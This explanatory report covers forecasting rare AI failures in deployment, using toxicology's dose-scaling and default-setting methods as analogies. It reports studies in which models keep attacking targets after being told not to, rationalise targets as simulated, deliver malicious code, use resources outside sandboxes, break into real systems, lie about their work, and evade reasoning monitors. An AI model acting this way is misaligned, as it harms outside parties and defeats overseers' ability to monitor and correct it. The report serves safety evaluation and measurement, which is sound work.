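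With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run, which implies a rate of at least 89% with 95% confidence. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. When the researchers also added a section that told the model not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

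The additions changed the model's answers to questions but not its actions. This is strong evidence against the reassuring explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information about the target. Its reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were also poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, though any developer who uses Claude to write code might have one. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training rewarded finishing the task, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

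The replays can't show exactly what the model believed when it attacked. The researchers asked again after each step, and as the work went on, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. So even if it answered correctly at the start, it may have changed its answer before the attack.

The replays also did not test the effect of suspecting an *alignment* test, because the additions concerned only whether the target was real. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may hold back, which makes the test rate too low, whereas thinking the target is fake may lead it to attack more freely, which makes the rate too high.

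### Comparing models that know more about the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
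| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The drop from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models is far too large to be chance. But the later models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore couldn't tell how much of the drop came from better training and how much from awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. Settling this would take an experiment that suppresses the later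 models' awareness in the same challenges.

GPT-5.5's zero attack rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead be too high, because the model might attack less often if it believed that the target was real. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because models also mistake real use for a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that, in the company's internal use, a model showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time. If the same share held for 100 million real episodes, the model would suspect that its surroundings were fake in 760,000 of them, and those episodes would be dangerous even if it were dangerous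 only when it suspected a simulation.

### What companies have counted in use

After release, a company can count events in real conversations rather than staged scenarios. But the published figures are easy to misread because some describe users and others the model's behavior.

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many people show signs of distress in a week. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time. The implied daily message counts below assume a total of 3 billion messages a day, the figure OpenAI gave that August.

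| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Implied users a week | Share of messages | Implied messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 300,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 900,000 |

In a forecast, these counts are estimates of the exposure N, which is how often the model faces a situation in which a failure would matter. They don't count failures, since someone who mentions suicide to ChatGPT may get a good answer, and only a bad answer is a failure. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

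OpenAI reported the quality of the answers separately. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 gave answers that met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% before. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million users, which gives 108,000 people a week, isn't a sound forecast. OpenAI also estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory answers in real traffic by 65% or more, but that reduction can't be turned into a count without the starting rate.

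When signs are this rare, a grader's false alarms can also outnumber the real cases, as OpenAI acknowledged. A grader that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 as a sign of psychosis would produce the 0.01% in the table even if no real cases existed.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, comes closer to measuring failures. It used a Claude model to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, the potential to lead users to distorted beliefs, value judgments that aren't their own, or actions they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

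| Severe potential for | Rate | Implied in the sample | Implied per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 | 77,000 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 710 | 48,000 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 | 17,000 |

These ratings depend on the model's answers as well as on the user. The researchers rated user states separately and found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. The grader was given only the conversation, so its ratings measure the potential for harm rather than what the person did afterward. The grader is also a much larger source of uncertainty than chance, which adds an error of only about 3% with 1,150 cases. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000, about 300 of the 1,150 cases would be mistakes.

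### Failures that nobody finds

Counts from deployment can also be too low, because failures count only if someone finds them. AISI treats its monitor's counts of attempted cheating as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases. That is reasonable only if reviewers have removed the false alarms, which raise the count.

A failure can go uncounted even when the grader would have recognized it, because the grader never examined the transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which no grader had examined. In August 2026, that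 set turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The transcripts came from tests, training and similar records, so they can't show how often users encounter such failures. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but that result is statistically compatible with a search that catches only 40% of such incidents. These four may also have been easier to find than average, because the company already knew what they looked like.

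Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also fail to flag an attack if the reasoning presents it as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that, for this reason, its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents. Models may also write less reasoning when they know about the monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that agents wrote noticeably less when OpenAI told them they were being monitored.

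A falling count may therefore mean that detection got worse, the same doubt that hangs over the drop in GPT-6 Astra's flagged actions.

Despite these gaps, surveillance after release can find failures far too rare for a test to catch reliably. In the earlier example of 100 failures a day, a monitor that catches only 10% of them would find about ten on the first day, whereas a test of 3,000 episodes has a 0.3% chance of containing one. Surveillance also picks up changes in how people use the model. But it detects harm only after it has happened, so it is a poor safeguard against failures that are catastrophic the first time.

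Companies can estimate how many failures they miss by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose a monitor finds 60 failures in a month, users report 40, and 12 appear in both lists. Users reported 12 of the monitor's 60, or 20%. If they reported 20% of all failures, the total is 40 divided by 0.2, or 200. The two lists contain 88 failures between them, so another 112 were missed. This method, called *capture–recapture*, underestimates the total when both lists contain mostly obvious failures, and it can't count kinds of failure that neither users nor the monitor ever detects.

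A company can reduce this bias by having experts read a random sample of the episodes that nobody flagged. But even if they find no unsafe behavior in 3,000 episodes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate among unflagged episodes, so rarer behavior could still be present.

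## Carrying a failure rate over to a more capable model

A company that has counted its current model's failures still has to forecast the next model's failures. Toxicologists do something similar when they test a chemical on mice and then set a limit for people. They have a rule for converting the dose and some evidence that the rule is roughly right.

### From mice to people

For chemicals that people swallow, the rule in EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), the cancer guidelines of the US Environmental Protection Agency, scales the daily dose by body weight to the power 3/4:

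human dose = animal dose × (human weight / animal weight)^(3/4).

A 70-kilogram person weighs about 2,300 times as much as a 30-gram mouse, but the dose that should carry the same lifetime cancer risk is only about 340 times the mouse's. Scaling the dose in proportion to weight would make it about seven times too high.

The evidence for EPA's rule comes partly from chemicals whose potency researchers could compare in animals and humans, and partly from physiology. For instance, daily food intake is roughly proportional to body weight raised to the 3/4 power, so a mouse and a person who eat food with the same concentration of a chemical get about equivalent doses. EPA intends the rule as an unbiased estimate with no safety margin, and people may be more or less sensitive to a particular chemical than it implies.

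The rule covers both how much of the chemical reaches a tissue and how strongly the tissue reacts. When toxicologists can use a detailed model of the body to calculate how much reaches the tissue, EPA suggests accounting for the reaction with either a factor of 3 or the square root of the usual scaling factor. The usual factor for a mouse is 7, and its square root is 2.6, so the two options give similar results.

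For harms other than cancer, regulators have traditionally divided the highest dose that does animals no harm by 10 for differences between species, and by 10 again for differences among people. If 50 milligrams per kilogram is harmless to the animals, the limit for people is 0.5. These factors began as round numbers based on judgment. Later data on how animals and people absorb, clear and respond to chemicals suggest that the factors are large enough for most chemicals but not for all. The factor for species also protects unevenly, because by the 3/4 rule, body size alone accounts for a factor of 7 out of the 10 when the animal is a mouse, but only 1.6 when it is a ten-kilogram dog.

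EPA does not apply the 3/4 rule to a child's body weight. The rule is based on data about differences between species, which may not apply to members of one species that differ in size, and children's cells also divide faster than adults'.

### Why AI has no such rule yet

There is no established equivalent for AI models. The simplest candidate would be

new rate = old rate × (new capability / old capability)^k.

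To use this formula, a developer would need a measure of capability to replace body weight, and a value of k that holds for many kinds of failure. So far, even the sign of k differs between measurements. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools became more common and needless requests for confirmation became less common. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, serious flagged actions roughly halved in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, but attempts to deliver malicious code more than quadrupled in AISI's hacking challenges.

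The 3/4 rule works partly because most chemicals pass through the same few organs, whose size and speed vary with body weight. AI failures have many different causes, and developers train against some of them. A company that sees a high failure rate in one model changes the training of the next, whereas human biology stays the same whatever the results in mice.

A developer could still borrow the idea of an uncertainty factor and base its size on how much failure rates have changed between releases. In the eight categories listed earlier for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, no rate rose more than about fivefold, so a factor of 10 would have covered them all. The same factor would have been too small in AISI's challenges, where GPT-5.5 made no attempts to deliver malicious code in 500 runs. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 7% is nearly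 12 times that.

### Steps, episodes and harm

A more capable model can change the chance of failure per step, the number of steps per episode, the number of episodes and the harm per failure. These four quantities in the forecast may move in different directions.

Suppose an agent takes T steps in an episode, such as commands it runs or messages it sends. Let h be the chance that a step goes wrong when all the earlier ones went right. As with a run of N episodes, the chance of getting through all T steps safely is (1 − h)^T, so the failure rate per episode is

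p = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

If the chance of failure at each step, h, is one in a million, the chance of failure in an episode, p, is about 0.01% for 100 steps and about 1% for 10,000 steps. Over 100 million episodes, that is about 10,000 failures with the shorter episodes and about a million with the longer ones, even though h is the same.

Longer episodes may also replace shorter ones. If users give an agent a million tasks of 10,000 steps instead of 100 million tasks of 100 steps, it still takes ten billion steps in total. The failure rate per episode rises a hundredfold, but the expected number of failures stays at about 10,000. A developer who reports only the rate per episode would make the new pattern of use look far more dangerous than the old one.

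The formula also assumes that h is the same at every step and in every task, which is doubtful. Suppose that one task in 100 carries a risk of one in 10,000 per step and the rest carry none. The average risk per step is still one in a million, but the overall failure rate is 0.63% at 10,000 steps and can never exceed 1%, whereas the formula gives 9.5% at 100,000 steps. If a failure depends only on how the model reads its instructions at the start, extra steps add no risk. The risk per step could also rise during an episode, as the agent meets more obstacles and tries more unusual ways around them.

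Testers can check whether the risk of failure is the same at every step by recording the step at which each failure happens. If the risk per step is constant and the total risk over an episode is small, about as many failures should happen in the second half of long episodes as in the first. If nearly all failures happen in the first few steps, the failure rate per task should be almost the same on long tasks as on short ones.

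Capability also changes the harm per failure. An agent that misreads an instruction may delete one file if it has access only to a folder, but it may delete a company's database if it manages the company's servers. Suppose the next model is 12 times less likely to fail at each step, but its tasks are ten times as long, people give it twice as many tasks, and each failure does three times the damage. As long as failures per task stay rare, the total expected harm is 10 × 2 × 3 / 12 = 5 times that of the current model.

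### How fast tasks are getting longer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that METR's time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

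If steps per episode grew at the same pace, the risk per step would have to halve every 3.6 months to keep the failure rate per episode constant. The table starts from 100 steps per episode and a risk of one in a million per step.

| Years from now | Steps per episode | Failure rate if risk per step stays the same | Failure rate if it falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
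| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.37% |

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change would put growth at between 8-fold and 13-fold a year. The time horizons were less stable, and one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the doubling time, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

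Single measurements are much noisier than the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published that March, she called her software forecasts much too conservative because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, METR's estimates for the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, so her original prediction may have been about right.

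None of this gives the number of steps agents take in real use. That number would grow tenfold a year only if several further conditions held. First, an agent's steps would have to rise in proportion to the time a task takes a human, but a better model may need fewer steps for the same job or do more in each one. Second, people would have to hand over longer tasks as soon as models could do them, but few would leave a week's work to an agent that succeeds half the time. Third, the average task would have to lengthen as fast as the longest feasible one, but many people will go on asking short questions.

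Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI performance on real work already differs from the benchmark trend. He compares internal task-length figures from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend based on other benchmark scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those lengths directly. A constant gap also would not change the growth rate. His more relevant finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

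The kind of task matters too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. If progress stays fastest where a computer can check the answer, episodes will lengthen most in areas like software. A tenfold yearly increase is therefore a reasonable high scenario for coding agents but not for ordinary chat.

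### Failure rates from one model to the next

The measured rate of an unsafe behavior can fall more than tenfold from one model to a later one. Anthropic's Siren test, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something that would help with the task, such as a file or a password, outside it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, the later Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

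The three rates show one large drop followed by no measurable change, since the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% could easily be chance. If the next model improved by the average of the two steps, its rate would be about 0.9%, and if it improved only as much as the last one did, about 2.9%. The three rates give no reason to prefer either forecast.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic separately counts reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorization. The rate of unauthorized use fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and then to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. Yet those models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so their low rate of misuse depends on them usually not using what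 they find there.

Anthropic has not fully established why the rates fell. According to 杨, its researchers think that training examples and practice environments with clear boundaries probably helped. Newer models also suspect more often that they are in a test. Because capability, training and test awareness all changed together, the drop doesn't isolate the effect of capability. It does show that more capable models don't always misbehave more in such tests.

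Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits in the agent's standing instructions, and told it to stop and report if it lacked permission, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. A 96% drop is a 25-fold reduction, about twice the reduction from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5 in how often the model used what lay outside. A developer comparing two models has to give both the same instructions, or the comparison will mix the effect of the instructions with that of the model.

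AISI's hacking challenges show that one company's trend is a poor guide to another's. Attempts to deliver malicious code became far rarer in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 but more common over three successive OpenAI models.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra also scored below its predecessor on staying within its authorized tasks and on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI shelved it in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These press reports give no failure rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can add the model to a series of failure rates across models.

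If a company releases only the models that pass its tests, a chart of released models will show steady or falling failure rates even when training often produces worse models. Because of this selection effect, the chart is a bad guide to the next model the company trains, which its own staff may use for months before any release. It can still be a fair guide to the next model the company releases, as long as the tests stay as strict and as accurate.

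### Model size and the kind of error

To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to train models of different sizes in the same way and count each model's unsafe actions on the same set of tasks, with tasks of different lengths. There is little evidence of this kind. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close, but it covers what errors consist of and does not count unsafe actions.

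They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats every time, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one run to the next, and *error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. The tasks included science questions, coding problems and questions about safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time.

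Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual were still more incoherent, although about as accurate as the others.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

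That conclusion describes the mix of errors, so a forecaster shouldn't read it as a failure rate. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a large model has an error of 0.10, of which 80% is variance. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is higher in the large model, but random error (the variance) has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08 and consistent error from 0.20 to 0.02.

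The mix of random and consistent failures affects how to test. If failures are mostly random, almost any long task can produce one, and the per-step formula is a sensible first guess. If they are mostly consistent, testers learn more from new prompts than from repeated runs. The largest Qwen3 model in the study had 32 billion parameters and the other models date from 2025, so the pattern may not hold for today's best systems.

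### Failures that the old model could not commit

The argument for extrapolating is that most releases change models gradually. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the old rates would stay the same did about as well as a full simulation. Anthropic also relies on continuity between models in its August 2026 risk report. The company uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that its newer ones are unlikely to have a severe and pervasive flaw that nobody has noticed. The same report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale."

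One way this can happen is simple arithmetic. A harmful act often requires that the model both tries and succeeds, so

failure rate = chance of trying × chance of succeeding.

Suppose an old model tries to break out of its sandbox in one episode in 100 but is so bad at it that only one attempt in 10,000 works. Its failure rate is one in a million, or 100 escapes in 100 million episodes. If the next model tries equally often but succeeds one time in ten, it escapes 100,000 times in the same number of episodes. The trend in successful escapes would have given little warning, but 3,000 test runs of the old model would have revealed around 30 attempts.

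The break-ins that Anthropic found in its old transcripts fit this pattern at least in part. According to Anthropic, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the open internet. A model too weak to break into a real network could have gone through the same faulty tests without causing an incident. But Anthropic missed one of the incidents for about seven months, so the failure had no known earlier rate partly because nobody had looked for it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

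Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's tests for biological weapons, where each model scores a little higher than the last. He expects that some model will eventually overcome the weaknesses that limit current ones, and he doubts that the tests will reveal this in advance. He also thinks it unlikely that this release has already done so. These judgments can both be right because a small chance at each release adds up over many releases.

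Extrapolation is therefore most defensible when the old model already fails often enough to count, both models take the same test under the same conditions, and the new model is only one release ahead. It is least defensible when the old model's failure rate is low because it lacks ability. Counting attempts only partly helps, because a model may not attempt what it identifies as beyond its ability, as with GPT-5.5 and the practical obstacles in AISI's challenges.

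Testers can remove some of those obstacles, for example by leaving a working password where the old model will find it, and see what the model does. They can't do this for abilities the old model lacks, such as following a plan over several weeks. For those, a developer can only count how often past releases brought a new kind of failure. If one of the last five did, the formula behind the 6-in-7 estimate for a developer's track record gives a 2-in-7 chance that the next one will. The formula doesn't predict how common or how harmful the new failure would be.

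## Cautious defaults when the curve is unknown

Regulators often have to set a limit for a chemical while the data still fit several curves, whose estimates of the risk at low doses differ a thousandfold or more. People are already drinking the chemical in their water, so waiting for better data leaves their dose unchanged. Regulators therefore agree beforehand on a *default*, an assumption they use when the evidence doesn't settle a question, and on what evidence would be enough to replace it.

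In the United States, the default method for estimating cancer risk at low doses is to extend a straight line down to zero dose. In its 2005 guidelines, EPA explains how its assessors draw that line and when they may use another method.

### From tumor counts to a straight line

The assessor starts by fitting a curve to the tumor counts, corrected for the tumors in untreated animals. EPA uses one standard fitting procedure for all chemicals, because curves that fit about equally well can differ several-fold even at the bottom of the observed range. A fixed procedure also keeps an assessor from choosing a curve for the result it gives. If the fit is poor, the assessor often drops the highest dose, where other toxic effects can distort the cancer response.

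The fitted curve gives the point of departure. Studies with about 50 animals per group can usually support estimates down to an extra risk between 10% and 1%, and studies of people can go lower. EPA takes the lowest dose that the data support and generally uses its lower 95% confidence limit instead of the best estimate. For a 1% extra risk, this limit is called the LED01. A small or noisy study has a wider interval, which gives a lower LED01 and a stricter standard, much as under Mantel and Bryan's rule.

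Starting low also matters because the most common tumor at high doses may not be the most common one at low doses. In the ED01 mouse study, the curves for bladder and liver tumors cross at a response between 1% and 10%. The bladder curve is steeper, so liver tumors are more common below that point. Similarly, an AI tester who sees mostly one kind of failure under hostile prompts could wrongly expect that kind to be the most common in ordinary use.

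Next, the assessor judges the chemical's mode of action, the sequence of key events that leads from its first contact with a cell to a tumor. A key event is a necessary step that scientists can observe, such as cells dying and their neighbors dividing faster to replace them. If the chemical damages DNA directly, or if people's existing exposures already drive the process (the argument from additivity), EPA expects cancer risk to rise in a straight line with dose at low doses. EPA also uses the straight line by default when nobody has established the mode of action.

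The line runs from the point of departure to zero, and its slope is

slope factor = 0.01 / LED01.

Suppose the LED01 is 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The slope factor is then 0.01 / 2, or 0.005, and the dose with an extra lifetime risk of one in a million is 0.000001 / 0.005, or 0.0002 milligrams per kilogram per day. For any chemical, this dose is the LED01 divided by 10,000. A person who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two liters of water a day would reach it if the water contained 7 micrograms of the chemical per liter. If the best estimate of the 1% dose were 5 milligrams per kilogram per day, using the best estimate instead of the lower limit would allow 17.5 micrograms per liter.

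EPA describes the slope factor as an upper bound, so one in a million is meant as an upper limit on the risk rather than a prediction. The risk would be far lower if the true curve were quadratic, but it would exceed that limit if the true curve were the steep Weibull curve.

### Evidence that displaces the line

Before 2005, assessors started from the default and asked whether new information justified departing from it. EPA now tells them to analyze the evidence first and to use a default only where a gap remains. For example, if there is no information about a chemical's effects on people, a common default is to assume that harm seen in animals could also occur in people (EPA, *Questions and Answers*, 2005).

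Most of the burden of proof still falls on whoever wants to use a nonlinear curve. They need enough data to establish the chemical's mode of action and conclude that it isn't linear at low doses, and the chemical must not show mutagenic activity that would suggest it is. If a chemical works in two ways, such as killing cells at high doses and causing mutations at low ones, EPA may use both linear and nonlinear approaches, each for its own range of doses.

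Chloroform, which forms when waterworks disinfect water with chlorine, met this standard. At high doses it kills liver and kidney cells in rodents, and the repeated regrowth can lead to tumors. Doses too low to kill cells should not cause tumors this way. EPA's scientists accepted this explanation in 1998, yet the agency kept its drinking-water goal at zero, the usual goal for a carcinogen. A federal appeals court struck down that goal in 2000 because the law required EPA to use the best available science, and EPA had already concluded that this explanation was the best available science. The agency later set the goal at 70 micrograms per liter.

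For a nonlinear carcinogen, EPA sets a *reference dose* by dividing the point of departure by uncertainty factors, such as the tenfold factors for differences between species and among people. EPA once used this method only for harms other than cancer, which it assumed had thresholds. It has dropped that assumption because experiments can hardly distinguish a true threshold from a curve that is very flat near zero.

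An official can use a reference dose to decide whether a dose is acceptable, but it doesn't estimate the risk at doses above or below it. So the official can't use it to predict the number of cases in a population, or to compare the cases avoided with the cost of avoiding them.

### Europe's margin of exposure

For chemicals in food that damage DNA, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses a *margin of exposure* instead of the straight line. This is the lower limit on the dose that causes a 10% extra risk in animals (the LED10 in EPA's terms), divided by the dose people actually receive. EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern. That threshold is the product of four factors of ten. Two are the usual ones for differences between species and between people, one covers differences in how well people repair DNA and control cell division, and one allows for starting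 from a dose that already causes tumors.

In 2015, EFSA applied this to acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food. The starting dose was 0.17 milligrams per kilogram per day, and the average adult took in about 0.0004, so the margin was 425. For toddlers with high intakes, the margin was 50. EFSA concluded that acrylamide was a concern without estimating how many cancers it causes. A straight line would put the average adult's extra lifetime risk at about one in 4,000, if people are as sensitive as the animals.

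Suppose the chemical in the earlier example has an LED01 of 2 and an LED10 of 20 milligrams per kilogram per day. The three methods then give these doses:

| Method | Calculation | Dose (mg/kg per day) | Risk there if the straight line is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, one-in-a-million risk | 2 / 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1 in 1 million |
| Margin of exposure of 10,000 | 20 / 10,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 100,000 |
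| Reference dose with a factor of 100 | 20 / 100 | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 |

The same experiment can lead to doses a thousandfold apart. For a chemical that damages DNA, the first two rows differ because of a choice about how much risk to accept and how to express it. The third row depends on a different scientific conclusion, that the mode of action is nonlinear. If that conclusion is wrong, people who receive the reference dose could face a risk of one in 1,000.

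### Scientific findings and policy choices

In 1983, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, tried to make such choices visible. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, distinguishes *risk assessment*, which estimates the harm, from *risk management*, which decides what to do about it given the law, costs and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two distinct so that an official who dislikes the cost of a limit can't quietly lower the risk estimate.

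But the committee recognized that the separation can't be complete. When the data fit several curves, choosing the straight line is partly a judgment about which mistake would be worse. The committee called such judgments risk assessment policy and asked agencies to write them down in general guidelines, before anyone knows which company a choice will hurt. EPA began work on its first cancer guidelines the following year.

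Guidelines also need a rule for when to abandon a default, and a second committee failed to agree on one in 1994. Some members wanted to judge a departure from a default both by whether it was scientifically plausible and by whether it tended to protect public health, while others emphasized plausibility. The committee left the criteria to EPA, which decided in 2005 that step-by-step criteria were neither possible nor desirable.

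A third committee recommended in *Science and Decisions* (2009) that an alternative replace a default only if it is clearly superior. The committee also objected to agencies' unwritten default of treating unstudied chemicals as if they posed no risk. AI safety reports can contain the same unwritten default. If a developer publishes failure rates for 20 behaviors, readers may assume that the rate for any other behavior is zero.

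The committee's most disputed proposal concerned the shape of the curve. EPA generally assumed a straight line for cancer and something like a threshold for other diseases. The committee wanted one approach for both, with three conceptual models:

- Each person's risk stays near zero until the dose passes some level, but illness and other exposures have already brought many people close to that level. The risk across the population is then linear at low doses.
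- Each person's risk again stays near zero at low doses, and the background doesn't contribute. The risk across the population is then nonlinear too.
- Each person's risk is linear, as it may be when any damage to DNA can start a tumor. So is the risk across the population.

Under this scheme, a chemical that harms the lungs or the heart could be assigned a straight line if the chemical adds to damage already under way. Rhomberg and colleagues argued against this idea in their 2011 paper, saying that the conditions for the first model rarely hold outside cancer. Crump and colleagues were also responding to this committee when they criticized log-normal tails.

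The committee was right that the biology should matter more than the name of the disease. But its scheme requires knowing whether a chemical adds to an existing process, and nobody knows this for many chemicals. In those cases the assessor needs a default for choosing among the three models, and the committee and the critics disagree about what it should be.

### What the radiation data show

The longest dispute over a straight-line default concerns radiation. Under the *linear no-threshold model*, or LNT, cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Scientists measure the dose in millisieverts (mSv), and for X-rays and gamma rays one milligray (mGy) counts as one millisievert. The average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human sources, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

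Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom researchers have followed since 1950. Ozasa and colleagues reported in 2012 that deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) rose with dose. Their best estimate of a threshold was zero, although the data were also consistent with one as high as about 150 mGy. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations influence radiation rules worldwide, describes the relation as proportional down to about 100 mGy. Below that dose, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

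The survivors received most of their dose in an instant, whereas nuclear workers receive theirs over years. INWORKS, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, is therefore closer to the conditions that regulators care about. In 2023, Richardson and colleagues reported that the workers' death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% interval of 27% to 77%. At that slope, 100 mGy raises the rate by about 5%. When the researchers looked only at doses below 100 mGy, the slope roughly doubled, though with a wider interval. (Pappas gives this range as under 100 millirem, which is a hundred times too low.)

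INWORKS lacked smoking records for most workers, so smoking could have distorted the slope. But leaving out lung cancer changed the slope only modestly, so smoking is unlikely to explain most of it.

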